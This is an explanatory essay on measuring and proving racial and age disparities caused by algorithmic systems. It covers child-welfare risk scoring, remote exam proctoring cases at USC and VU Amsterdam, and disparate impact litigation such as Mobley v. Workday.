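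The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Removing the staff would have widened the gap considerably. Removing the tool would have widened it by 3.3 points according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, or by 0.7 points if we compare the first two rows of the table. The studies cover different years, and one counts children while the other counts reports, which may explain some of the difference. A county deciding whether to keep the tool needs the comparison with staff alone, while a county that wants to cut staff and rely on the score needs the comparison with the tool alone.

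Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool, so their study is not strictly a third-party audit. Cheng and colleagues did not help develop it, but they depended on the county for data and access to its offices.

In November 2018, the county stopped using public assistance records as an input to the tool. Its staff also change. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior workers who had done the job before the tool existed. As those workers leave, decisions may move closer to what the tool alone would produce, although the study found no racial differences in how experience affected decisions.

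Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment at another child-welfare agency, where access to a score reduced racial disparities among low-risk children. Only about 4% of the children involved with that agency were Black, so the result may not apply to Allegheny County. Cheng and colleagues also cite a study of bail decisions in which judges' overrides of an algorithm's recommendations increased the racial gap. A deployer that relies on staff to correct its software should therefore record the score, the recommendation and the final decision in every case, so that it can measure what its own staff do.

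## Remote exam proctoring, where the components are hard to separate

In Allegheny County, researchers had both the scores and the final decisions, so they could compare the tool with the staff. The components of remote exam proctoring are harder to separate. The software watches students through a webcam while they take an exam at home, so its results depend on their lighting, laptops and internet connections as well as its own code. Universities relied on it heavily during the Covid-19 pandemic, and some Black students complained that it had trouble detecting their faces.

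### From a student's face to an accusation

At least eight links connect a student's face to an accusation of cheating.

| Link | How it can produce a gap | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | A dark face shows less detail in a dim room or against a bright window | The student, within limits |
| Webcam | A cheap camera loses detail in shadow | The student |
| Connection | Lost images can interrupt the exam or look like an absent student | The student and the internet provider |
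| Face detection | The model may find lighter faces more reliably | The vendor |
| Behaviour rules | The software may treat a face it has lost as a student who has looked away or left | The vendor |
| Flag threshold | A small difference in detection can become a large difference in flags | The vendor, sometimes the university |
| Instructor's settings | Strict settings turn more lost faces into flags | The instructor |
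| Human review | A reviewer may trust the flag, or judge similar recordings differently | The university |

Face detection only checks whether a face is present. According to *Watching the watchers* (2022), exam software generally also uses face recognition to confirm that the right person takes the whole exam without looking away.

Failures in this chain can cause two harms. Before the exam, a student whose face the software cannot find may be unable to open the questions. During the exam, the software may flag her as suspicious. VU Amsterdam, a Dutch university, says that reports of suspicious behaviour go to the teacher and the examination board, who decide what to do.

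Mike Olsen, chief executive of the vendor Proctorio, has defended such tools by saying that they flag behaviour and do not directly identify cheaters (The Christian Science Monitor, *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition*). This defence applies only to the second harm, because reviewing the recording later cannot restore the time a student lost at the start. Review can also fail. In *AI Proctoring*, Mita (2023) describes a student whom software flagged for reading a question aloud, and who then received an academic infraction that put her scholarship at risk. The school eventually expunged the infraction, but she had to contact the administration and the vendor herself.

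The threshold for flagging a student can greatly enlarge a disparity in face detection. Suppose the software checks for a face 100 times during an exam and flags the student if it finds none in more than 10 checks. Suppose also that it misses lighter-skinned students' faces in 5% of checks and darker-skinned students' faces in 10%. If the checks are independent, it will flag about 1% of lighter-skinned students and 42% of darker-skinned ones. Raising the threshold to 20 misses would reduce this to fewer than 0.1% of either group, but the software might then fail to flag someone who left the room for a fifth of the exam.

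In practice, missed detections come in runs because a dark room stays dark, so changing the threshold would probably have less effect than this. But an auditor who saw only the flags could not tell a poor detector from a strict threshold.

### The University of Southern California task force

After the University of Southern California (USC) moved its teaching online in March 2020, it asked a task force to find out whether its proctoring software treated students of colour differently. Ananny (2022), a member of the task force, describes its work in *Seeing Like an Algorithmic Error*. The task force confirmed that the software's face detection had a higher error rate for darker-skinned students than for lighter-skinned ones.

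Ananny gives no error rates and does not explain how the task force confirmed the difference. Johnson (2023), in *Getting Beyond 'Minimizing Harms' of Algorithmic Systems*, writes that the task force "dug into the data", but Ananny describes no analysis of exam records. Ananny's account is therefore better evidence of how the vendor responded than of the size of the disparity.

The vendor suggested that students of colour light their faces from the front and keep their heads as still as possible. It also promised an update to make the system more accurate, but said the university could not have the improvement independently verified. The task force did not know whether the vendor would disclose the new error rate, the new model's thresholds, or the share of flagged students who were students of colour. The error rate would have helped it assess the detector, and the thresholds would have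 helped it assess the vendor's choice of cutoff. Comparing students of colour's share of flagged students with their share of all exam takers would have shown whether they were flagged more often.

The task force then looked for other places where the system might be failing. Each explanation would have made someone different responsible, but the task force did not test the explanations against each other.

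| Explanation | Who would have to act | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The student's face is badly lit | The student | Buy a lamp and sit still |
| The detector works less well on dark skin | The vendor | Train it on more data or improve the model |
| The software expects a quiet room with nobody moving about | The university | Provide suitable rooms or change the exam |
| Staff trust the flags too readily | The university | Train reviewers to question them |
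| Large classes depend on timed, supervised tests | The university | Teach smaller classes or adopt an honour code |

The task force had confirmation only for the detector. It suspected that students' ability to find a quiet room depended on their social and economic circumstances. It also questioned whether staff could learn quickly enough to recognise biased patterns in the flags, but Ananny acknowledges that the task force had no evidence about the staff.

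Ananny argues that people must decide how much of the surrounding system to examine before they can identify an algorithmic error. This is a useful warning about responsibility, since a vendor that tells students to buy lamps makes them deal with its product's weakness. But the explanations are not equally good, and a test could determine whether a better detector would close the gap.

In January 2021 the university dropped the product, Respondus Monitor. The USC Office of the Provost's *Letter to USC Faculty* cited concerns about fairness and privacy, and said the university might reconsider if the vendor's changes addressed those concerns. The letter does not mention skin tone, so staff at other universities could not have learned about the error rates from it.

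The provost had told the academic senate that nobody at USC had reported an incident, according to the USC Academic Senate's *Draft Minutes January 2021* (2021). Ananny likewise writes that the task force found no evidence of harm or discrimination. That finding is compatible with the higher error rate, since a weakness in one component does not prove that more students of colour faced accusations. But the task force apparently did not have the figures to check whether they did.

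### Robin Pocornie's case against VU Amsterdam

Robin Pocornie took online exams at VU Amsterdam in 2020–21 as a master's student in bioinformatics. She said Proctorio's software repeatedly failed to detect her and displayed messages such as "face not found" or "room too dark". It also shut her out during an exam several times, and she had to log in again. She said it recognised her only after she pointed an extra light at her face, according to NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color* (2023).

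Pocornie complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the body that had investigated the Dutch childcare-benefit checks. In December 2022 it made an interim ruling that she had presented enough facts for a presumption of discrimination. The Institute's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022) explains that both sides agreed the software had caused her trouble, and that academic research had found face detection generally works less well on darker skin. She could rely on this general research because she had no effective way to examine the software herself.

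The university had answered with a denial from the vendor, an outside study that the vendor had commissioned, and its own log data, which it said did not show that Pocornie had unusual login problems or an unusual number of restarts. The institute was not satisfied, because the study was not public and the log data did not provide a proper comparison with other students. The university had not supplied other students' average login times, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022). The university had ten weeks to produce better evidence.

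The university then submitted a statistical report by one of its professors, according to Bits of Freedom's *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023). In October 2023 the institute ruled that the university had not discriminated by using the software. Ad Valvas, the university's independent news outlet, reported in *'VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint'* that the institute accepted that Pocornie's login problems had other causes, including a poor internet connection and her glasses. The institute also excused the university for not testing the software for bias, because staff under pressure from the pandemic had relied on the vendor's information.

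But the university had taken seven months to deal with Pocornie's complaint, and the institute attributed this delay to racial discrimination. It found discrimination only in how people handled her complaint. The vendor later ended its contract with the university over this finding, according to Proctorio's *Our Commitment to Our Principles*.

#### Whether the logs could settle the question

Login logs can show whether one student had more trouble than most, but this is a poor test for disparate impact. Suppose 1,000 students take an exam, 50 of them dark-skinned, and the webcam check fails for 15 of those 50 (30%) and 95 of the other 950 (10%). A dark-skinned student who complains will not look exceptional, because 95 lighter-skinned students had the same problem, even though her risk was three times that of a lighter-skinned student. The university could discover this difference only by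 adding each student's skin tone to the logs.

The other possible causes do not rule out skin tone either. A detector might recognize a light-skinned face with glasses but fail on a dark-skinned face with the same glasses. To separate the two effects, the university would have to compare Pocornie with lighter-skinned students who wore glasses. A bad connection could easily explain a restart, but it less obviously explains a message that the room was too dark. The lamp suggests that lighting mattered, but it does not show whether a lighter-skinned student in the same room would have needed one.

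The logs could therefore support the conclusion that Pocornie's difficulties were not unusual, but not that the software worked equally well for all skin tones. The institute did not rule out discrimination by such software in other cases, according to Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023). Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group that had analysed the professor's report and found it unconvincing, criticised the institute for considering Pocornie's case in isolation. The ruling is easier to defend as a narrower finding about whether VU Amsterdam had discriminated against this student. The university itself describes the finding as one about "this individual case" in its *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023).

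How officials explain a failure can affect who bears the consequences. In a 2021 decision published by VU Amsterdam, an appeals panel considered the case of another student who had missed two exams after trouble with Proctorio. It found that the technical problem was on her side and that she had not tried hard enough to fix it in time. Nothing in the decision suggests that skin tone was involved, but a student whose face the detector missed could get the same answer if the university treated the lighting as her responsibility.

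### What studies by skin tone have measured

Part of the software runs on the student's computer, so some researchers have tested the detector without the vendor's help. Lucy Satheesan examined the code of Proctorio's browser extension and found face-detection files with the same names as those in OpenCV, a free image-analysis library. The two detectors performed identically on the same set of faces, and a security researcher reproduced her analysis, according to Motherboard's *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms to Detect Faces*.

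An article on techyes.pages.dev reports that the detector missed Black faces more than half the time and found fewer than 75% of faces even in the group for which it worked best. The account is secondhand, so the figures need checking against Satheesan's own. If they are right, the detector was racially uneven but would also have failed many white students. The university's reply to Pocornie that other students had login problems too would then be true but would not count against her explanation.

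Satheesan's test isolates the detector, but an exam webcam may produce a better or worse picture than the test images. The software also has many chances to find a face during an exam, and the vendor may have changed the detector since the test. Foley & Lardner's *Watching the Watchers* (2022) describes a broader technical study, in which researchers reverse-engineered four proctoring products used by US law schools and the state boards that license lawyers.

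*Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* instead measured which students the software flagged in real exams. The researchers examined the software's reports to instructors on about 357 students, using one exam from each of four courses. They classified skin tone by hand from high-resolution photographs, and students reported their own race and sex. The software was significantly more likely to mark Black students and students with darker skin as needing review for possible cheating. At least 1,500 US universities used the same product.

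The study is more direct evidence of disparate impact than a test on photographs, because a flag can lead to an accusation. But it was observational, so we cannot tell from it which component was responsible. Darker-skinned students may have had dimmer rooms or worse cameras, or the detector may have lost their faces more often than other students' under the same conditions. The study also averaged only about 90 students per course, which limited comparisons between groups within a course, where the instructor's settings would be the same.

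The Dutch broadcaster RTL Nieuws also found that Proctorio failed to recognise Black people more often than others, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *Proctorio herkent zwarte mensen vaker niet*. Proctorio's *Response to RTL Nieuws* accepts that face detection depends on lighting, but this does not answer the complaint, since dim light may affect some skin tones more than others. *Gender Shades* does not settle the question either, because it tested how well software classified people's sex, not whether it could detect their faces.

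### An experiment to separate the components

With the vendor's help, an auditor could test the lighting, camera, detector and threshold separately. She could recruit 125 darker-skinned and 125 lighter-skinned volunteers and measure their skin tone with an instrument. Each volunteer would take the same ten-minute mock exam twice, once in dim light and once in good light, in random order. Everyone would follow the same script and nobody would cheat, so every flag would be a false alarm.

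Two cameras side by side, one cheap and one good, would record each sitting. The auditor would then run each person's four recordings through two detectors, each at two thresholds, for 16 results per person. Because both detectors would receive the same video, differences in how people moved could not explain a difference between the detectors' results.

| Arm | What the auditor changes | Function needed from the vendor |
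|---|---|---|
| Lighting | The brightness at the volunteer's face | Test accounts, and a log of whether the software found a face in each image |
| Camera | Which recording of the same sitting the software receives | A way to submit recorded video instead of a live webcam feed |
| Detector | The face-detection model | A switch to another model while everything else stays on the same version |
| Threshold | How many missed faces trigger a flag | The score behind each flag, so that the auditor can apply other cut-offs |

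She would keep the instructor's settings fixed throughout. To test the effect of the connection, she could drop some images from a recording and resubmit it, but she would need a log that distinguishes a lost connection from a missing face. The university could test human review by giving reviewers the same recordings with and without the software's flags.

Suppose that, with the cheap camera and the current threshold, the experiment gave these results:

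| Lighting | Detector | Darker-skinned volunteers flagged | Lighter-skinned volunteers flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim | Current | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Good | Current | 8% | 6% | 2 points |
| Dim | Replacement | 12% | 9% | 3 points |
| Good | Replacement | 6% | 5% | 1 point |

Better lighting alone would remove 28 points of the gap, a better detector alone would remove 27, and both together would remove only 29. As with the benefits office's data and threshold, the separate effects cannot simply be added, because the gap would come mainly from using this detector in dim light. Either change would almost eliminate the gap, so the vendor could truthfully recommend better lighting while the students asked for a better detector. The university would then have to decide whether hundreds of students should buy lamps or the vendor should replace its model. Replacing the model is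 usually more reasonable, because the vendor can fix the problem once for everyone.

The sample would be large enough to detect a much smaller effect. If dim light raised the flag rate by 14 points for darker-skinned volunteers and 4 points for lighter-skinned ones, and never removed a flag, 125 people in each group would give the auditor about an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

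The auditor should also add some volunteers who cheat, or she will not know whether a more lenient threshold lets more cheating through. *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* describes a useful model. The researchers hired 30 students and asked six to cheat in ways of their own choosing. They told five of the other 24 to act nervously, to test whether the software would mistake nerves for cheating. Staff who did not know the students' roles also reviewed the videos.

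An experiment cannot measure how often students take exams in dim rooms, so the university would need a survey or a sample of real recordings. If 30% of each group took exams in dim rooms, the invented results would imply a gap of about 10 points in real exams (0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 2).

Without the vendor's cooperation, the auditor could still vary the lighting and camera through ordinary accounts, if the contract permits it, and might be able to extract the detector as Satheesan did. She would need extra sittings because she could not replay the recordings. The threshold would be the hardest part to test, since she could not tell from the flags alone how close an unflagged student came to it.

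### Whether to act before the cause is known

A university that finds a disparity may want to wait until it knows the cause, and there are good reasons to be careful. A new detector would do little if most of the gap came from poor connections, and one student's complaint may have an explanation unrelated to skin tone. Ending remote exams would also create problems for students who cannot physically come to campus, a group VU Amsterdam mentions in its statement. Human invigilators may be biased too, and honest students lose out if others cheat.

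But while the university waits to find the cause, the software continues to disadvantage the same students. Waiting also rewards a vendor for withholding the information the university needs. The USC task force could have waited indefinitely for an error rate that it had no right to verify.

The case for dropping the software is stronger once someone has measured a serious disparity and there is a workable alternative. Although repairing the software requires knowing the cause of the disparity, a university can stop using it without that knowledge, because stopping removes the detector, the threshold and the flags together. It can resume using the software later if the vendor provides error rates by skin tone and allows an independent test. A single complaint is a weaker reason to stop, but it is a good reason to immediately give that student another way to take the exam and to start measuring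 disparities.

Between these two positions, a university could let students begin the exam when the webcam check fails and have a person confirm their identity afterwards, disregard flags based only on a missing face, or offer a supervised room on campus. These measures help whether the lamp, the camera or the detector is at fault, but not if the software also misjudges some students' eye movements, so the university should keep comparing flags by group. According to Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Online Proctoring*, the institution now permits the technology only for students whose programmes require them to study abroad.

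Ananny also worries that universities might treat equally accurate face detection as permission to keep watching students at home without asking why they need to. An experiment on the detector would not address that objection, and a university that considers the surveillance itself unacceptable has no reason to wait for the results.

Before switching the software off, a university should save the flags, settings, version numbers and reviewers' decisions, and strictly limit who can see them. Otherwise it may lose the evidence needed to identify the cause or to help students already accused. It should do this early because the vendor may end the contract first, as VU Amsterdam discovered.

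## Proving disparate impact in law when the system is opaque

A claimant in a US court usually has to identify the practice that caused the disparity, whereas a university can stop using proctoring software without knowing which part of it fails. Identifying the practice is hard when a vendor's software, an employer's settings and a recruiter's judgment all contributed to a rejection.

### The three steps of a US claim

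Under Title VII, the employment law that the Supreme Court applied in *Griggs*, a disparate impact claim has three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists and the employer refuses to adopt it.

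Congress wrote these steps into the law in 1991. Two years earlier, in *Wards Cove*, the Supreme Court had ruled that an employer only had to offer evidence of a legitimate reason, which the claimant then had to disprove. Congress moved that burden back to the employer but still required claimants to identify a specific practice.

Selection rates and significance tests help with the first step, as long as they measure the effect of the practice the claimant is challenging. For the third step, a claimant needs evidence like the hospital study's tests of models with different target variables.

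Other US laws have different rules, and some of the differences can end a case early.

| Law | What it covers | Main difference from Title VII |
|---|---|---|
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Workers aged 40 and over | The employer needs only a reasonable factor other than age, and federal appeals courts have ruled that job applicants cannot sue for disparate impact, though some trial courts elsewhere allow it |
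| Fair Housing Act | Renting, selling and financing homes | The Supreme Court has stressed a "robust causality requirement" |
| Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | Programmes with federal funding | Private claimants cannot sue for disparate impact |

If the benefits office were in the United States, the legal-aid clinic could not use Title VI to bring its case (last row), even with excellent evidence of a threefold disparity. It would need a state law or a different kind of claim, such as the public-notice claim that succeeded in Arkansas.

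### When the elements cannot be separated

Title VII has an exception for claimants who cannot isolate a single practice. If they show that the elements of a decision process "are not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice. A memorandum from the law's sponsors gave the example of minimum height and weight requirements for prison guards, which together served as a test of strength.

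Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply for a job. The software recommends 200 men and 120 women, and recruiters interview half of the recommended men and half of the recommended women. If the employer kept these counts, a claimant can show that the disparity arose in the software, so she should challenge the software's recommendations. If the employer recorded only the 100 men and 60 women who got interviews, she can calculate the overall impact ratio of 0.6 but not the effect of each stage. She then has a good argument for treating the process as one practice.

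A claimant challenging a single model rarely needs the exception, however many inputs the model has, because the claimant can challenge the score as a practice without knowing how the model combines those inputs. A chain of several programs and human decisions is a harder case.

Secrecy alone may not show that the elements cannot be separated. If the vendor has the scores but refuses to share them, it can argue that the elements are separable and that the claimant should ask the court to order disclosure. Her argument is stronger if nobody kept the scores. The answer is less clear when the scores exist but the court will not order the vendor to produce them. The words "for analysis" give her some support, because she cannot analyse records she cannot get, but a court could read the phrase as describing the process itself.

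Even under the exception, the claimant has to prove that the process as a whole caused the disparity, and the employer can then try to justify it. Congress did not add the exception to the age discrimination law, and this disadvantages the largest group of plaintiffs in the leading case about hiring software.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruitment software and that every company rejected him. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

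#### The vendor as an agent

Workday replied that discrimination law covers employers, while it only sells software. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this defence in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The relevant laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. She held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants, whether people or software do the work.

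Lin was concerned that Workday's argument might leave nobody responsible. She asked the company about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its software to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not know, so they would not have discriminated intentionally, and under Workday's argument the vendor would not be liable either.

The judge dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she accepted that using screening algorithms was a specific practice and relied on the number and timing of the rejections. This was enough at a stage when the court had to assume that his allegations were true, but it would not prove a disparity at trial.

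#### The "unified policy"

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes Workday's AI recommendation system as a "unified policy". Whether that system disadvantages older applicants has the same answer for the whole group, so she thought they could try to prove the disadvantage together.

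Workday objected that customers can switch its AI features on or off. Judge Lin therefore limited the group to people whom the AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened but not recommended, and whose result had reached the employer or caused an automatic rejection. For example, Candidate Skills Match compares an application with the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". An applicant labelled "low" could qualify, but Lin left the exact cut-off for later.

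Workday would not be liable if the software merely applied criteria the employer had chosen. Lin compared that situation to an employer sorting applicants by age in a spreadsheet.

Workday also argued that the effect could vary between employers. Lin answered that claimants can use statistics to prove the net effect of a common policy even if some parts of an organisation show no disparity. This is legally reasonable, but pooling applicants from different jobs can mislead, as the pymetrics data showed. A sound analysis would compare older and younger applicants for the same position and then combine the results.

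The ruling was preliminary. The court applied a standard close to plausibility, and Workday could challenge the group again once both sides had gathered evidence.

#### Disputes over the evidence

The plaintiffs first had to find out which employers had used the AI features. HR Dive reported that Workday objected to revealing its customer list, saying this would be "unfairly prejudicial" to its customers. Under the court's *Order Re Opt-In Plan* (2025), applicants instead told an outside administrator where they had applied, and the administrator checked those employers against a confidential list from Workday. Applicants who passed could join the case, but they would later have to prove that the AI had not recommended them.

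Some of the delay came from the plaintiffs' lawyers rather than from secrecy. Lin criticised them in her *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (January 2026). They had received a customer list in October but had not subpoenaed any customer. They also appeared not to have opened some of Workday's documents for months.

*California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes two important disputes that the plaintiffs lost in May 2026. First, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its customers' applicant data. A year earlier, Lin had thought Workday could probably access the data it needed to notify applicants, because its contracts made an exception for court orders. Beeler found that the exception did not give Workday legal control of the data, because Workday had no right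 to obtain the data on demand. Meanwhile, some of the employers the plaintiffs had subpoenaed had told them to ask Workday.

Second, Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also ruled that Workday did not waive the privilege by publicly mentioning that it tests for bias, so a vendor can advertise its testing and still withhold the results from plaintiffs.

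Beeler did order Workday to produce reports about its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools for its own hiring. The reports may help show whether Workday knew of possible disparities. But a standard workforce report counts employees and leaves out rejected applicants, so nobody can calculate a selection rate from it.

An auditor working on a similar case should ask the court early for subpoenas to the employers. The most useful records would be each applicant's score, outcome, and age or graduation year, along with the dates the employer switched each feature on or off.

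#### The motion to break up the group

By November 2026 more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim. On 10 November Workday asked the court to decertify the group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments:

- For the overwhelming majority of the plaintiffs, there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them.
- The disputed features came from two companies, used different training data and depended on each customer's settings.
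- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they had obtained did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation.
- The plaintiffs reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

The last argument is weaker than it looks. People joined the case because employers had rejected or ignored them, so they would be likely to report similar experiences whether or not an employer had the feature switched on. A better test would compare older applicants with younger ones. For example, if employers using the feature interviewed 10% of older applicants and 16% of younger ones, while other employers interviewed 14% and 16%, the gap would be 6 percentage points with the feature and 2 without it. Comparing the same employers before and after they enabled the feature would be better still, because employers that choose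 to use it may differ from those that don't.

The missing analysis of age and causation is a more serious problem because both are part of the first step of the claim. If the plaintiffs cannot get applicants' ages, they could estimate them from graduation years, as Lin suggested in 2025.

If Workday wins, the age claims will become individual suits, as Mills notes. Each person who sued would need statistics about thousands of other applicants to prove a disparity. The plaintiffs have separately asked the court to certify nationwide classes alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software has a disparate impact on anyone.

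### SafeRent, CoreLogic and the landlord's part

Housing cases raise the same question about vendors. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts with a housing voucher, alleged that a landlord rejected her because of a low score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening company. She and another applicant argued that the score relied on credit history, ignored vouchers, which pay much of the rent, and disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent replied that landlords made the decisions. In 2023 a federal judge let the race discrimination claims continue.

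SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million and accepted five-year limits on its scoring of voucher holders. It did not admit wrongdoing, and no court ruled on whether the score was discriminatory.

CoreLogic, another screening company, went to trial and won. Carmen Arroyo had asked her landlord to let her disabled son, Mikhail, move in with her. The landlord checked Mikhail's criminal history with CoreLogic's CrimSAFE software and refused. According to Orrick's *Second Circuit finds no Fair Housing Act liability* (2026), the refusal relied on records that the software had identified using criteria the landlord had chosen.

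Arroyo and a fair-housing group argued that CoreLogic's screening had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants. In 2020 the trial judge found their national and state statistics sufficient to put the issue in dispute, according to Cohen Milstein's *Connecticut Fair Housing Center et al. v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions*. As in *Griggs*, general-population figures supported the claim, although they did not describe the actual applicants.

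The plaintiffs in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2026) lost their disparate impact claim on causation. In February 2026 the appeals court upheld the verdict on that claim, holding that a vendor does not cause a refusal simply by giving a landlord a report that highlights a criminal record, as a legal blog explains in *No disparate impact liability against third-party criminal screening company servicing apartment building* (2026).

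A reasonable counterargument, made in a brief published by the housing-law organisation NHLP, is that a screening company helps make housing unavailable when it interprets someone's records and applies the landlord's criteria to them. The federal government also supported the plaintiffs on appeal, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*.

| | SafeRent | CoreLogic | Workday |
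|---|---|---|---|
| What the vendor supplied | A score from its own formula | Criminal records that met the landlord's criteria | Match labels and rankings from its models |
| What the customer controlled | Whether to accept the applicant | The criteria and the final decision | Which features to use and, according to Workday, whom to reject |
| Outcome for the vendor | Settled | Won after a trial | Undecided |

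The cases are broadly consistent with Lin's spreadsheet comparison. A claim against a vendor looks stronger when the vendor supplies its own judgment about people than when it only applies the customer's rules. But three cases under different laws and at different stages do not establish a general rule. The CoreLogic ruling concerns the Fair Housing Act and binds federal trial courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

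Both companies may have contributed to the refusal, in the sense used for attributing a disparity, because a different filter from CoreLogic or a different policy from the landlord might alone have let Mikhail Arroyo move in. His mother got the landlord to change its decision by complaining to a state agency, but her complaint did not change the screening product. A claimant who is unsure which company controlled the outcome should consider suing both, so that neither can blame a company that is not in the case. The claimant should also obtain the contract, the settings and a count of how often the landlord overruled the software.

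### Whether algorithms suit disparate impact law

Many legal scholars think that algorithms make discrimination harder to prove. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue the opposite. Their case rests on three properties of algorithms:

- **Consistency.** A program applies the same criteria to everyone, while a manager's judgment may vary with mood or fatigue. This makes it easier to detect a pattern.
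- **Replicability.** An expert can run the program again with different inputs or test a less discriminatory version.
- **Flatness.** A model is one fixed process, whereas a person's decision mixes explicit criteria with bias, emotion and workplace culture.

Kim and Eisler contrast Workday with the retailer in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011). Women who worked for Wal-Mart challenged pay and promotion decisions made by thousands of managers, and the Supreme Court found no common practice connecting their claims. Kim and Eisler think an algorithm supplies the missing common practice. They also point out that disparate impact law has always dealt with a black box, the human mind, by examining outcomes.

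One of their opponents, Pauline Kim (not the Kim of the 2026 essay), called the doctrine "a poor fit" for data-driven hiring in a 2017 article. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst raised a major objection to the second step in 2016. They argued that employers can justify a practice by showing that it predicts something relevant to the job, which is what machine learning is designed to do. A model might pass this test because it has learned from biased data.

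Kim and Eisler reply that a company will struggle to justify a model it cannot explain. This seems too optimistic, because the company could show that people with high scores perform better even if it cannot explain how the model calculates the scores. The claimant's best answer may be to challenge the target variable. For example, if the model predicts who will stay for a year, she can argue that staying is a poor measure of doing the job well.

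Kim and Eisler's argument about flatness works better for a model than for a whole decision system. The same model can have different effects when employers choose different settings and recruiters give its recommendations different weight. Workday's latest motion relies on these differences. The "unified policy" ruling that Kim and Eisler cite helps their argument, but it was only a preliminary decision.

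The two sides agree more about evidence. Kim and Eisler accept that most claimants do not know an algorithm was involved and cannot see results by group. They would therefore prioritize letting testers with invented profiles sue, requiring companies to report outcomes by protected group, and giving regulators a right to audit aggregate results. Their model for the reporting requirement is the annual workforce report that the EEOC now wants to abolish. Reporting outcomes would probably help most with disparate impact, since tests with invented profiles can miss it.

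Kim and Eisler are persuasive about what an expert could do with full access to a model, but *Mobley* shows that claimants can still be far from having that access after more than three years in court.

### Danfoss and the burden of proof in Europe

EU law can shift the burden of proof to the defendant when a system is opaque. Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, paid workers in the same grade the same basic wage but added individual supplements for qualities such as flexibility and training. Employees could not tell how the company had calculated their supplements. Their union could show only that men earned on average about 7% more than women.

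In 1989 the European Court of Justice ruled that an employer whose pay system totally lacks transparency must prove that the system does not discriminate if a woman shows that women's average pay is lower than men's across a relatively large number of employees. She does not have to find out which pay supplement caused the gap. Otherwise, the employer could defeat equal-pay claims by keeping its system secret.

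The court also allowed the employer to justify rewarding training by showing that the training mattered for the work. But if supplements for the quality of work consistently favoured men, the employer must have misapplied the criterion, because the court did not accept that women's work would generally be worse.

EU legislators later adopted a broader rule for discrimination cases. Once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the defendant has to disprove it. The Dutch human rights institute applied this rule when it asked VU Amsterdam to answer Robin Pocornie's complaint about exam software.

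US law differs mainly in the first step. Under Title VII, an employer has to justify itself only after the claimant has linked the disparity to a practice or shown that the elements of the process cannot be separated. Under *Danfoss*, an unexplained disparity in an opaque system can be enough to shift the burden of proof to the employer.

The European rule has limits. *Danfoss* requires figures for a fairly large group, and a rejected applicant seldom has them. In *Meister* (2012), the same court held that an applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else or on what basis. But a national court could count the employer's refusal to give any information as one of the facts suggesting discrimination. The defendant may also win after the burden shifts, as VU Amsterdam did on the claim about its software.

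### The law in December 2026

The US government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In its June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department went further and questioned whether disparate impact liability under Title VII is constitutional. Such opinions do not bind the courts. As Kim and Eisler note, they may guide the executive branch, but a later administration can reverse them.

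Housing policy has moved in the same direction. The housing department, HUD, announced in September 2025 that it would prioritize cases of intentional discrimination, and withdrew its guidance on proving disparate impact, according to NCLC's *Comments To HUD on DI Proposal* (2026). It has since proposed to remove its disparate impact regulations.

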